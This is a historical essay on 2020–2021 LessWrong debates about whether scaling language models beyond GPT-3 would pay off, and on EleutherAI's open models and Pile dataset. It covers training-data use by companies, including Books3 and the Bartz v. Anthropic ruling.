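If money was not the obstacle, Gwern needed another explanation for why OpenAI was alone. He described it as a startup betting on a secret, that the scaling hypothesis is true. In his view, OpenAI could not expect to beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by making the bet, and each success would bring in money for a larger model.

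According to Gwern, DeepMind held the weak scaling hypothesis. Its researchers expected to need another decade or two and felt safe because they had so much talent and private code. They would spend heavily on a method once they had seen it work, as they did with AlphaZero. They also believed that a machine as intelligent as a rat would be most of the way to human intelligence, so they did not see language as an urgent problem. He thought Google Brain was too practical. It built very large networks when it expected to use them in a product like Google Translate.

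Gwern concluded that the rivals had the hardware, the budgets and the people but lacked "the courage of their convictions". According to the summary, few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race. He suggested watching whether anyone began training models of this size besides the usual large laboratories and a few others, including Connor Leahy's new group EleutherAI.

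Gwern introduced the July version of this account with "as far as I can tell", and he was judging as an outsider, from what the laboratories had published and what researchers wrote on Twitter. For Google the evidence was mixed. Jeff Dean had shared Sutskever's confidence in large networks by 2015, and the T5 team had found that bigger models were a good use of extra compute. Google had not built a GPT-3 by mid-2020, but that shows how it chose to spend its money, not necessarily what its researchers believed.

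Gwern uses Legg's words to define the belief he attributes to DeepMind, but says in a footnote that he was thinking mainly of Hassabis and wasn't sure about Legg. Elsewhere in the essay, he lists Legg with Moravec, Sutskever, Amodei and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber among the few who had been right all along.

Gwern does not claim to have originated the scaling hypothesis. He says that Google and DeepMind did not believe in it "the way that Sutskever, Amodei and others" at OpenAI did, and he quotes Sutskever saying that the field had lacked conviction as well as data and compute. OpenAI's own list of contributions is consistent with this. It credits Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, Sutskever with advocating such models early, and Amodei with designing and leading the research. Brown and colleagues also thanked Paul Christiano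 for "early discussions of language model scaling", but he was both a LessWrong writer and their colleague at OpenAI at the time.

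## The argument on LessWrong after GPT-3, 2020 to 2021

Gwern thought the money and computers for a much larger model already existed, but that nobody outside OpenAI had the conviction to use them. From July 2020, other members of LessWrong argued about how soon someone would build such a model, whether it would be much more intelligent than GPT-3, and whether they should discuss this where Google's executives might read it.

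A member called orthonormal made one of the boldest claims in a post titled "Developmental Stages of GPTs", arguing that GPT-3's successors might need "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" to become transformative, meaning able to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it," orthonormal wrote. This is close to the strong scaling hypothesis, but it gives no probability. In *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, a thread from that August, one participant gave a 90% chance of transformative AI before 2025. That estimate depended mostly on two unverified assumptions, that orthonormal was right and that a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would appear within months.

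### Jones's sums

The second assumption came from Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020), he predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. He rounded their combined spending to $100 billion a year, so a $1 billion language model would take 1% of it. Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market. Jones thought executives only had to ask when language models would turn a profit instead of seeing them as blue-sky research.

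The compute might also get much cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia V100 chips that cost $10,000 each and did 30 trillion operations a second. A petaflop/s takes 33 of them, or $333,000 of hardware, and spreading that over a year gives roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A $1,000 graphics card could in principle do 125 trillion operations a second of the kind neural networks need, which would lower the price to about $25 per petaflop/s-day. At that price, GPT-3's compute would have cost $91,000. Jones doubted that anyone could get so much out of the hardware, because if they could, someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner, but he considered $25 a useful lower bound.

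He then looked for limits other than money.

| Possible limit | The difficulty | Jones's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1,000 times the compute would call for about 10 trillion tokens | unlikely to matter, since the world's 130 million books contain more than that |
| Length of text the model can read at once | with the standard design, doubling the length quadruples the computation | probably solvable, though perhaps not within months |
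| Links between chips | 500,000 chips would have to work together instead of 500 | possibly serious |
| Supply of chips | GPT-3 used about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter | several projects 100 times larger could exhaust the supply |
| Competition | rivals could train similar models and push profits towards zero | minor at first |
| Running costs | a model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 a page to use | minor, since people cost more |

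Jones assumed that training data should grow with the square root of compute. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.27 would have given only about 2 trillion tokens. The square root was a better guess, close to what DeepMind researchers measured in 2022.

The scaling laws themselves posed a more awkward problem, because Kaplan and colleagues' formulas began to contradict each other above a certain amount of compute. GPT-3 had already used more than a third of that amount, and a project 100 times larger would use 36 times that amount. Jones was surprised that nobody else had raised this and suspected he had misunderstood something. A commenter had noticed the same problem and concluded that data would run short before compute did. Gwern replied that the point where the formulas crossed was very vague, and that GPT-3, which processed longer passages than the models Kaplan and colleagues had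 tested, was still on the scaling curve.

Jones did not claim to know what a model with 1,000 times the compute would be like. If it was obviously better than people at a wide range of paid work, he expected investment to grow until the largest models took a substantial share of the world's output. If not, he expected the world to have a "HyperGoogle" and progress to slow to the usual rate of improvement in computer chips.

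### Finnveden's curves

In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried to estimate how much better a larger model would be. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020), he plotted the few-shot scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper against each model's loss. He used loss rather than size because OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the small ones. The extra training made the small models unusually good for their size, so a trend line based on size would understate the benefit of making models larger.

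Finnveden rescaled every score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result. On a test with two choices, 75% correct becomes 0.5. He then grouped the tests into eleven categories and gave each category equal weight. OpenAI's own average had turned sharply upwards at GPT-3, the largest model, but much of that upturn came from arithmetic, which had ten tests when a typical category had four or five. With equal weights, the upturn was much smaller. Most categories had improved steadily and at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored roughly as expected from the smaller models.

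To find out what a lower loss would cost, he used another of Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, which combines the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.74} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{0.103}$$

In the formula, *N*<sub>c</sub> and *D*<sub>c</sub> are constants. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. Reaching a given loss with the least compute requires keeping the two terms inside the brackets in a fixed proportion, so *D* grows as *N*^0.74 and compute as *N*^1.74. A model ten times larger therefore needs 5.5 times the text and 55 times the compute.

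Finnveden extrapolated the scores with both straight lines and S-shaped curves. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic near the top of the scale and the S-shaped curves to be somewhat pessimistic.

| Compute compared with GPT-3 | Approximate cost at 2020 prices | Would the model do nearly as well as possible on the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $100 million | he would be somewhat surprised |
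| 1,000 times | $1 billion | about the least that could be enough |
| 10,000 times | $10 billion | it might |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | $100 billion to $1 trillion | more likely than not |

Finnveden thought better algorithms and cheaper chips could reduce the last figure to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. Jones had also estimated that 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would cost about $1 billion, and he thought it plausible that a model trained with that much compute would surpass people at much of their work. Finnveden, by contrast, thought that even a model that mastered the tests would probably not automate most of the economy, though it should handle customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance.

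Finnveden cautioned that none of the tests required long-term planning or new scientific ideas. Test designers often threw out questions that existing models could answer, so a low score might only mean that a test was good at finding a model's weak points. With so few data points, he couldn't tell where an S-curve would start to level off. He later published two follow-ups comparing his curves with newer models.

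### Why nostalgebraist expected disappointment

Finnveden assumed that better test scores meant a more capable model. Nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, questioned that assumption in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He drafted it in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, adding notes where he had changed his mind.

He divided the enthusiasts' argument into four premises and accepted three of them. He agreed that people could keep lowering the loss with more compute and data. He also agreed that the loss might fall to the level set by the true randomness of text, though nobody had much evidence either way. Finally, he accepted a version of the pretraining thesis, which held that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.

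He rejected the premise that models would become smarter fast enough to matter. The scaling curves are important if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but useless as a forecast if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times, even if the rest of the argument is true. The abilities people care about might also emerge only with the last tiny reduction in loss, which would be the hardest to achieve.

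Enthusiasts usually replied that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist thought nobody had measured this properly. A mouse will show that it can solve a maze if there is food at the end, but GPT-3 has no incentive to do its best on a test, because it was trained to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes. A prompt therefore measures both whether the model can do a task and whether it can infer which task the tester wants, and larger models get better at both.

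He supported this by comparing GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a much older Google model. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which was 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to bring out most of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size had achieved very little. He wrote in July that nobody knew which. In November he withdrew that claim because he had overlooked a March 2021 paper. The paper described a way to train the prompt itself, and this method made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

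Experiments by janus, another pseudonymous writer, supported his suspicion about few-shot learning. When GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often just repeated the French or printed a blank line instead of attempting a translation. It seemed that GPT-3 could already translate French and the examples just indicated that it should.

Nostalgebraist also offered a reason to expect gradual progress. Raising the probability of a correct word from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on that word by a full bit, while raising it from 50% to 51% lowers it by only 0.03 bits. Training therefore rewards a model for becoming passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. He had read tens of thousands of samples, many from a blog bot he ran on successively larger models, and he thought the larger models just went longer before saying something senseless. One GPT-3 sample, a Harry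 Potter plot summary, has Dumbledore die and then turn up alive in the hospital wing before the text becomes a cheerful film review. He predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes less often, but that they would be just as bad.

His November notes weakened this part of the argument. He had written that arithmetic was the only sudden jump he knew of, but early results from BIG-bench, a large and varied set of tests, showed some other abilities appearing abruptly at around 100 billion parameters.

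### How small gains could add up

Janus liked the post but argued in the comments that gradual improvement could still turn a useless model into a useful one quite suddenly. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and a single bad one ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time.

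Nostalgebraist said he hadn't thought of this and that it might explain the jump in arithmetic. But ordinary writing also takes many steps, and its quality had improved smoothly. He replied that the argument applies only while a model's accuracy is passing through the right range for a particular task.

Writers on LessWrong also disagreed about what GPT-3 was doing when it seemed to reason. Janus found that it sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when asked in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the request looked like programming documentation. Janus took this to mean that the model had the ability but couldn't always use it. Nostalgebraist thought it was averaging over compressed memories of programming tutorials. He wrote that his own reasoning felt like a "babbler" proposing ideas and a "critic" rejecting most of them, and that GPT-3 had only the babbler.

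Janus saw GPT-3 as the seed of a larger system and answered that people could build the rest around it. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up part of the strong scaling hypothesis, because someone would still have to design that system.

### Yudkowsky's different objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not fit easily into either camp. In discussions MIRI published in November 2021, he and Paul Christiano debated whether AI would improve smoothly or leap ahead. Yudkowsky expected a leap, as he had in his debate with Robin Hanson, and he thought GPT-3 lacked the core of general reasoning that would make such a leap possible. Christiano said GPT-3 felt "much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's".

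Gwern objected in the comments that the smooth loss curves didn't show when models would start to do interesting or useful things. OpenAI's researchers may have believed in scale, but in 2015 they couldn't have said that interesting behaviour would begin at about a billion parameters. No one could have known from the loss alone that a model would be useful at 0.80 bits per character and largely useless at 0.90. Gwern and nostalgebraist agreed on this but drew opposite lessons from it.

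In December 2021, Yudkowsky's essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" attacked forecasts that start from the computing power of the brain, including Moravec's and Ajeya Cotra's. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. This didn't reassure him, because he thought someone might discover a more efficient method long before hardware reached Cotra's estimate.

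### A persuasive essay for OpenAI's rivals

The most influential reply to Jones's post in 2020 was Gwern's comment on why Google and DeepMind had not built a GPT-3. When a reader offered to share the comment on Reddit and Hacker News, another commenter objected that it was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with" OpenAI. The commenter thought OpenAI cared more about the public good than most AI laboratories, so encouraging its rivals could do harm.

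Jones replied that technology executives could easily wonder on their own why a competitor had something they lacked. He thought OpenAI had done far more to prompt the question by giving outside developers access to GPT-3. The commenter answered that having a thought is very different from acting on it. Carmakers had known for fifteen years that electric cars were the future, but most had been slow to switch.

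Gwern's own theory makes the worry harder to dismiss, because if the rivals had the money, chips and people and lacked only conviction, a persuasive essay could supply it. But nobody in the thread had evidence that an executive had read the essay or changed a budget because of it.

The discussion was already public. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen had shared Gwern's comment on Twitter, and the technology site Slashdot reprinted the opening of Jones's post on 28 July. LessWrong's staff considered the risk before promoting the post to more readers. The staff member who promoted it reasoned that many machine-learning researchers already held similar views, that Jones paid more attention to safety than the next writer on the subject probably would, and that promotion would mainly reach people who worried about safety.

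### Would others have scaled anyway?

In August 2020 LessWrong members discussed in another thread whether OpenAI's work was increasing the risk of a catastrophe. One member thought it probably was, because the company seemed to be trying to reach general intelligence as fast as possible by a route its competitors weren't taking. The same member admired the company's caution over releases and its limit on investors' returns.

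Another commenter argued that building large models early was safer. If nobody scaled up existing methods, researchers might solve all the difficult problems first, and then a single large purchase of computers could produce a superhuman system with no warning. The member who started the thread asked what would happen if OpenAI reached general intelligence during the acceleration, before the later period that early scaling was supposed to make safer.

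Much of the dispute was about what other companies would have done without OpenAI. The commenter who favoured early scaling pointed out that Nvidia and Microsoft had already trained very large models almost incidentally. The commenter argued that these companies didn't need a theory of intelligence to see that bigger models worked better, and would have reached the same point at most a few years later, one paper at a time.

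Gwern replied that a few years could decide who reached general intelligence first, and that they were a large part of the time remaining if it was close. Companies had also ignored profitable uses of neural networks for years before 2012, so an obvious commercial advantage did not guarantee that anyone would pursue it. He noted that in the 86 days since the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG. That was weak evidence, since a company that started planning the day the paper appeared might easily have needed longer.

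The answer also depends on what one imagines in OpenAI's place. Commenters in the thread settled on a world with OpenAI's researchers but not the company. In that world, Sutskever and Amodei, who had both worked at Google, would still have believed in scale. They might have persuaded Google to build a large model, or spent years asking for the money.

### Nine months later

GPT-3 also made some readers wonder whether safety researchers had prepared for the wrong kind of AI. Under Jones's post, one commenter complained that much of their work would help with a hypothetical system, not the ones companies were building. Others defended the older research, arguing that people lose years of productivity when they change fields and that a laboratory focused on the AI of 2010 might have been a laughingstock by 2015. But opinion was shifting. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a later sceptical post,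 quotes the programmer Zac Hatfield-Dodds writing in July 2021 that "prosaic alignment might be the only kind we get", meaning safety work on AI built with roughly existing techniques.

By the spring of 2021, no company had announced a project with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, and a reader asked Jones whether he had changed his mind. He replied that he now found his post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger within 18 months of the post, but thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. He thought the money for much larger models still existed, but that persuading the people who controlled it was "apparently much harder than I thought". He added that he was not unhappy about this.

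Jones thought he had gone wrong partly by assuming that others would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had. He had dropped everything to move into AI safety, but he knew of nobody else who had, even among people he would have expected to.

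## EleutherAI: building GPT-3 in the open, 2020 to 2026

Andy Jones knew of nobody else who had changed course because of GPT-3, but a few people on a chat server had already started trying to reproduce it. Their group, EleutherAI, began in July 2020 and planned to give the model away. Its largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, but several companies trained much larger models on text that EleutherAI had collected.

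### A half-joking proposal

Shawn Presser, the programmer who had taught GPT-2 to play chess, ran a server for machine-learning hobbyists on the chat service Discord. Connor Leahy, who had made a faulty copy of GPT-2 the year before, was a regular there. According to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, he was joking when he suggested that they "give OpenAI a run for their money". EleutherAI's history of its first year reproduces Leo Gao's reply, "this but unironically".

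Leahy, Gao and a third founder, Sid Black, soon moved to a server of their own. They first called it LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Leahy still had free use of Google's TPUs through the programme he had used for GPT-2. The founders didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

The group had ties to LessWrong and to Gwern. Leahy had withheld his GPT-2 copy in 2019 after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. Gwern visited the new server while members were still struggling with Google's software, and Black welcomed him to the "tensorflow mesh wastelands". Members also wrote about safety for the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. Unlike the Baidu and OpenAI papers on scaling laws, the group's 2022 paper on its largest model cites forum posts, by nostalgebraist and several others. It cites them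 on safety, but cites Kaplan and colleagues for the claim that bigger models do predictably better.

Most of the early members came from elsewhere. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe them as mainly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and compare the group's work to Linux development, where anyone can read the code and suggest a fix. Ten members wrote about their time in the group for its first-year history. One had heard of it on another Discord server, one had followed a link from Reddit, and Stella Biderman, a mathematician who later became its director, had come through a friend. None of the ten mentioned LessWrong. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who was still waiting for access to GPT-3, became interested in AI safety only after joining.

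Phang and colleagues thank Google's TPU programme, three computing and AI companies, an online archive called The Eye and the investor Nat Friedman for their support. They name no rationalist or AI safety charity.

Two similar groups, BigScience and LAION, also produced open models or data in these years. Phang and colleagues say that neither paid much attention to the risk of AI escaping human control, which EleutherAI had discussed from the start. So hobbyists could evidently organise such projects without the forums. The forums mostly gave EleutherAI a reason to do the work, and perhaps gave Leahy some of his confidence that it mattered. When he explained his belief in scale to VentureBeat in early 2021, he cited GPT-3 itself as "strong evidence" that current techniques might be enough to create powerful models.

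### The Pile and Books3

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the group had to collect its own. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe the result, 825 gibibytes (about 886 billion bytes) of mostly English text from 22 datasets, 14 of them new. They expected a model trained on many kinds of writing to know more subjects than one trained almost entirely on web pages.

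A model that trains on the Pile reads some sources more often than others. If source *i* has size *s<sub>i</sub>* and the model reads it *e<sub>i</sub>* times, its share of the training is

$$w_i = \frac{e_i\,s_i}{\sum_j e_j\,s_j}$$

| Source | Size in gibibytes | Times read | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 227 | 1 | 18.1% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 90 | 2 | 14.4% |
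| Books3 | 101 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
| Web pages that Reddit users had upvoted | 63 | 2 | 10.0% |
| Scientific preprints | 56 | 2 | 9.0% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 95 | 1 | 7.6% |
| US court opinions | 51 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 32 | 2 | 5.1% |
| English Wikipedia | 6 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Thirteen others, including patents, film subtitles and the Enron emails | 103 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 16.1% |

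One weighted pass through the Pile comes to about 395 billion tokens, compared with the 300 billion that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Books3 was the part that was later disputed in court. Presser had made it from a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for books, and The Eye hosted it. It contained 196,640 books, many of them recent and under copyright. Gao and colleagues disclosed its source. They included it because books are long, and a model needs long documents to learn how to keep a story or an argument coherent. BookCorpus2, a collection of books by unpublished writers, was only a sixteenth the size of Books3.

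To test whether varied training text helped, EleutherAI trained models the size of GPT-2 on the Pile and on two collections of web pages. The model trained on the Pile was better at predicting every part of the Pile. That result proves little, since it had been trained on the same kinds of text, but it also did better on some outside tests. BigScience, which included some EleutherAI members, ran a fairer comparison in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). It trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile and on two web collections, using 112 billion tokens for each, and tested them on new tasks without giving them examples. The model trained on the Pile scored highest, one of the web-trained models scored slightly lower, and the other scored much lower.

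Gao and colleagues also proposed the Pile as a test, and measured the loss in a way that avoids the mix-up of units in Gwern's essay. They converted a loss of *ℓ* nats per token into bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

The Pile has about 0.293 tokens per byte, so a loss of 2 nats per token is 0.85 bits per byte. Bits per byte doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so researchers can use it to compare models from different laboratories.

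On this measure, the GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold access to improved steadily with size, and Gao and colleagues saw no diminishing returns. But OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, so Gao and colleagues assumed that the smallest had 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI later revised this to 350 million. By that estimate, the same improvement took a 500-fold increase in size instead of a 65-fold one, and the gain from each tenfold increase was about a third smaller than their chart implied.

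### Four sets of models

| Model | Released | Parameters | Hardware | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Google TPUs | somewhat worse than OpenAI's models of the same size |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google TPUs | about equal to OpenAI's 6.7-billion version |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 96 Nvidia A100 graphics cards | between the 6.7-billion version and full GPT-3 |
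| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | Nvidia A100 graphics cards | a research tool, not a competitor |

The group thought of GPT-Neo as a rehearsal and left the finished models on its hard drives for months before releasing them. It was surprised by how many people wanted them. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the larger GPT-Neo got about 62% of the answers right, compared with 67% for OpenAI's model of the same size. BigScience's 1.3-billion-parameter model also beat the GPT-Neo model of the same size after training on the same data, so GPT-Neo's training procedure probably had room for improvement. After GPT-Neo, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built GPT-J with simpler software.

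Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe the largest model in full. They trained it for 1,830 hours, or about 76 days, on roughly 470 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 5.7 × 10²² operations, a little under a fifth of what GPT-3 took. Trying different settings at this size was impractical, so they chose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, between the values OpenAI had published for its 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models. They discovered a small programming mistake too late to start again, but later tests on small models suggested it made no difference.

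The table gives the percentage of correct answers without examples in the prompt. OpenAI had not confirmed the size of the smaller GPT-3 model.

| Test | GPT-J (6 billion) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | GPT-3 (about 6.7 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.3 | 72.0 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 25.9 | 19.6 | 40.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 51.8 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 59.2 |
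| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 38.0 | 33.4 | 43.5 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 23.8 | 57.0 | 2.5 | 76.9 |

The arithmetic results are interesting because GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic had been one of the best arguments that scale brings new abilities. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88% of two-digit additions right and GPT-NeoX got 99%. A Facebook model with 13 billion parameters, trained on more ordinary text, got no more than about 5%. How large a model must be before it can add therefore depends heavily on its training data.

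Black and colleagues suspected that the equations in the Pile explained the difference. They also warned against concluding that their models had learned to reason about numbers, because other researchers had found that GPT-J does better on calculations that occur more often in the Pile, which means at least some of this ability was memory.

### Why nobody there built the full-size copy

EleutherAI never trained a 175-billion-parameter model because it never had enough hardware. The members calculated that a model like GPT-3 would take more than two years to train on the TPUs that Google lent them. Around Christmas 2020, CoreWeave offered them free graphics cards, which seemed to solve the problem. CoreWeave was a cryptocurrency miner turning itself into a cloud-computing company, and in return it wanted public thanks and an open model that its customers could use. VentureBeat reported that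 EleutherAI's copy of GPT-3 might be ready by August 2021.

By that summer the software could handle 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide shortage of graphics cards had delayed the hardware. The 96 cards that trained GPT-NeoX would have needed about fourteen months to do GPT-3's computation at the same pace. Gwern had argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction, not money. EleutherAI had plenty of conviction, but without a large budget it reached 20 billion parameters rather than 175 billion.

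In May 2022, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta that performed about as well as GPT-3, and Meta offered to share it with interested researchers. EleutherAI then had much less reason to build its own equivalent of GPT-3. In a March 2023 retrospective, EleutherAI explained that it had started training models because researchers needed them to study and nobody else would provide them. Now that others did, it could get on with the research.

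Pythia came out of that change. It includes models of eight sizes, each trained once on the Pile and once on a version without duplicates. All the models trained on the same version were given the same text in the same order, and the group saved 154 copies of each model during training. Researchers can therefore find out when a model learns a fact or a skill, and whether a larger model learns it sooner. Outsiders couldn't do this with OpenAI's or Google's models because they had no access to the training data or the intermediate copies.

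Stella Biderman later told US senators that three of the group's models had each been "the largest open source language model in the world". This is true only of models built like GPT-3, because Google had released the 11-billion-parameter T5, which works differently, in 2019. Phang and colleagues limit the claim to English models of GPT-3's type and leave out an 11-billion-parameter model from Facebook because it worked so badly.

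### The case for release

EleutherAI's founders worried about advanced AI, and the 2021 post *Why Release a Large Language Model* explains why they were giving language models away anyway. It argues mainly that OpenAI had already caused more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed how simple the method was. Anyone with enough money could now repeat it, and several companies in China, South Korea and the United States were doing so. The founders expected a few powerful actors to do most of the harm, and thought that keeping the model private would not stop them.

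They also argued that safety researchers needed large models to work on, because some abilities appear only in large models and OpenAI sold GPT-3's answers without letting customers look inside the network. The founders took "extremely seriously" the possibility that the first transformative AI would be little more than a bigger transformer, an idea known as the strong scaling hypothesis. If this was right, researchers could learn about a dangerous future system by studying smaller models of the same kind. GPT-3 had been in use for a year without disaster, so the founders considered models of that size safe enough to publish. They wrote that they would not release one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

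The post says that if volunteers with donated computers can put together a model like GPT-3, "then just about anyone can". But the volunteers had not built such a model, and never did. The companies they listed are good evidence that a rich organisation could copy GPT-3, but not that anyone could.

The argument about research has held up better. Black and colleagues list several papers that depended on open models. In one, Nicholas Carlini and others measured how much of its training text a model can reproduce word for word, which required access to both the model and the text.

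Critics of open release worry that it helps people racing to build more powerful systems as much as it helps safety researchers. Black and colleagues acknowledged this risk but thought it was small in their case because the leading companies already had better models. They added that this reasoning might not apply to releases in other circumstances.

*Publication decisions for large language models*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX about two months sooner (one to six months) and Meta would have finished OPT about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). The ranges are wide, and the estimates are one person's judgement. If they are roughly right, open code saves a large company very little time and a small group much more. This supports Black and colleagues' view of the leading companies.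 It is less reassuring about start-ups, which might enter the race earlier with free code, data and models.

Another objection comes from Leahy's own 2019 essay, where he argued that researchers should not undercut a laboratory that delays a release out of caution. A year later he was trying to undercut OpenAI. He could reply that the situation had changed, since OpenAI was by then selling access to GPT-3 and had licensed the model to Microsoft. Those decisions are harder to see as caution that others ought to protect.

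His later views moved further from open release, though they did not strictly contradict the 2021 post, which had already said that some models would be too dangerous to release. In 2022 he and Black founded Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and it adopted a policy for keeping dangerous findings secret. When he formally stepped down from EleutherAI, he wrote that AI was advancing rapidly and that the problem of making it safe was "still far from being solved". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

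### What companies took

Several companies used the group's data, and their own papers or court records show what they used. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists some of the early users.

| Builder | Model | Parameters | Material from EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | the Pile |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 11 of the Pile's 22 parts, including Books3 |
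| Anthropic | early assistant models | up to 52 billion | parts of the Pile, including code, court opinions and subtitles |
| Meta | LLaMA | up to 65 billion | Books3 |

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, used the Pile to train a model slightly larger than GPT-3 before EleutherAI had finished a model one-ninth that size.

The largest documented use of the Pile was at Microsoft and Nvidia. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) lists fifteen training datasets and the weight of each. Eleven came from the Pile and made up about 61% of the training, with Books3 alone making up 14%. The engineers picked the parts of the Pile they considered best and added newer web pages, which they filtered in much the same way as Gao and colleagues had. They also based their tests on EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program that runs standard tests on language models under the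 same conditions.

Meta used less. According to *LLaMA* (2023), Books3 and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg together made up 4.5% of the training data, or about 63 billion of the 1.4 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Meta described Books3 as publicly available. *Dolma* (2024), which compares the training data of well-known models, also lists Books3 among LLaMA's sources.

Anthropic's paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) cites the Pile, and Biderman and colleagues list the parts that Anthropic's models trained on, which do not include Books3. The evidence about Books3 comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the judge found that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021, knowing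 that it consisted of pirated copies. Anthropic was then at most two months old, and the paper on the Pile had come out on 1 January. Books3 was also available separately, so Mann may not have got it from the Pile. Anthropic later trained models on portions of Books3 and of two far larger pirate libraries, from which it took at least seven million more copies.

The judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. His *Order on Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let other authors join the case over the two larger libraries but not over Books3. It also records that Anthropic's models suffered a "performance hit" when the company stopped using pirated books, so the books were useful to the company, although most of them had nothing to do with EleutherAI.

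These records are good evidence that companies used EleutherAI's materials, but not that EleutherAI, or anyone on the forums, persuaded them to believe in scale. Mann was the second-named author of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, so he already knew that large models worked. Nvidia had trained Megatron-LM and Microsoft had trained Turing-NLG before EleutherAI existed. Companies that already intended to build large models needed text, and the Pile was free, well documented and ready to use. Without EleutherAI, they would probably have spent some extra weeks collecting data.

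### From chat server to institute

By 2023 many of the people who had built the models had moved on to other work. Gao went to OpenAI to work on safety. Black later left Conjecture for the British government's AI Security Institute. Louis Castricato started CarperAI, a lab for training models on human preferences, and Tanishq Abraham started MedARC, which applies AI to medicine. Others found jobs in the field partly through people they had met on the server.

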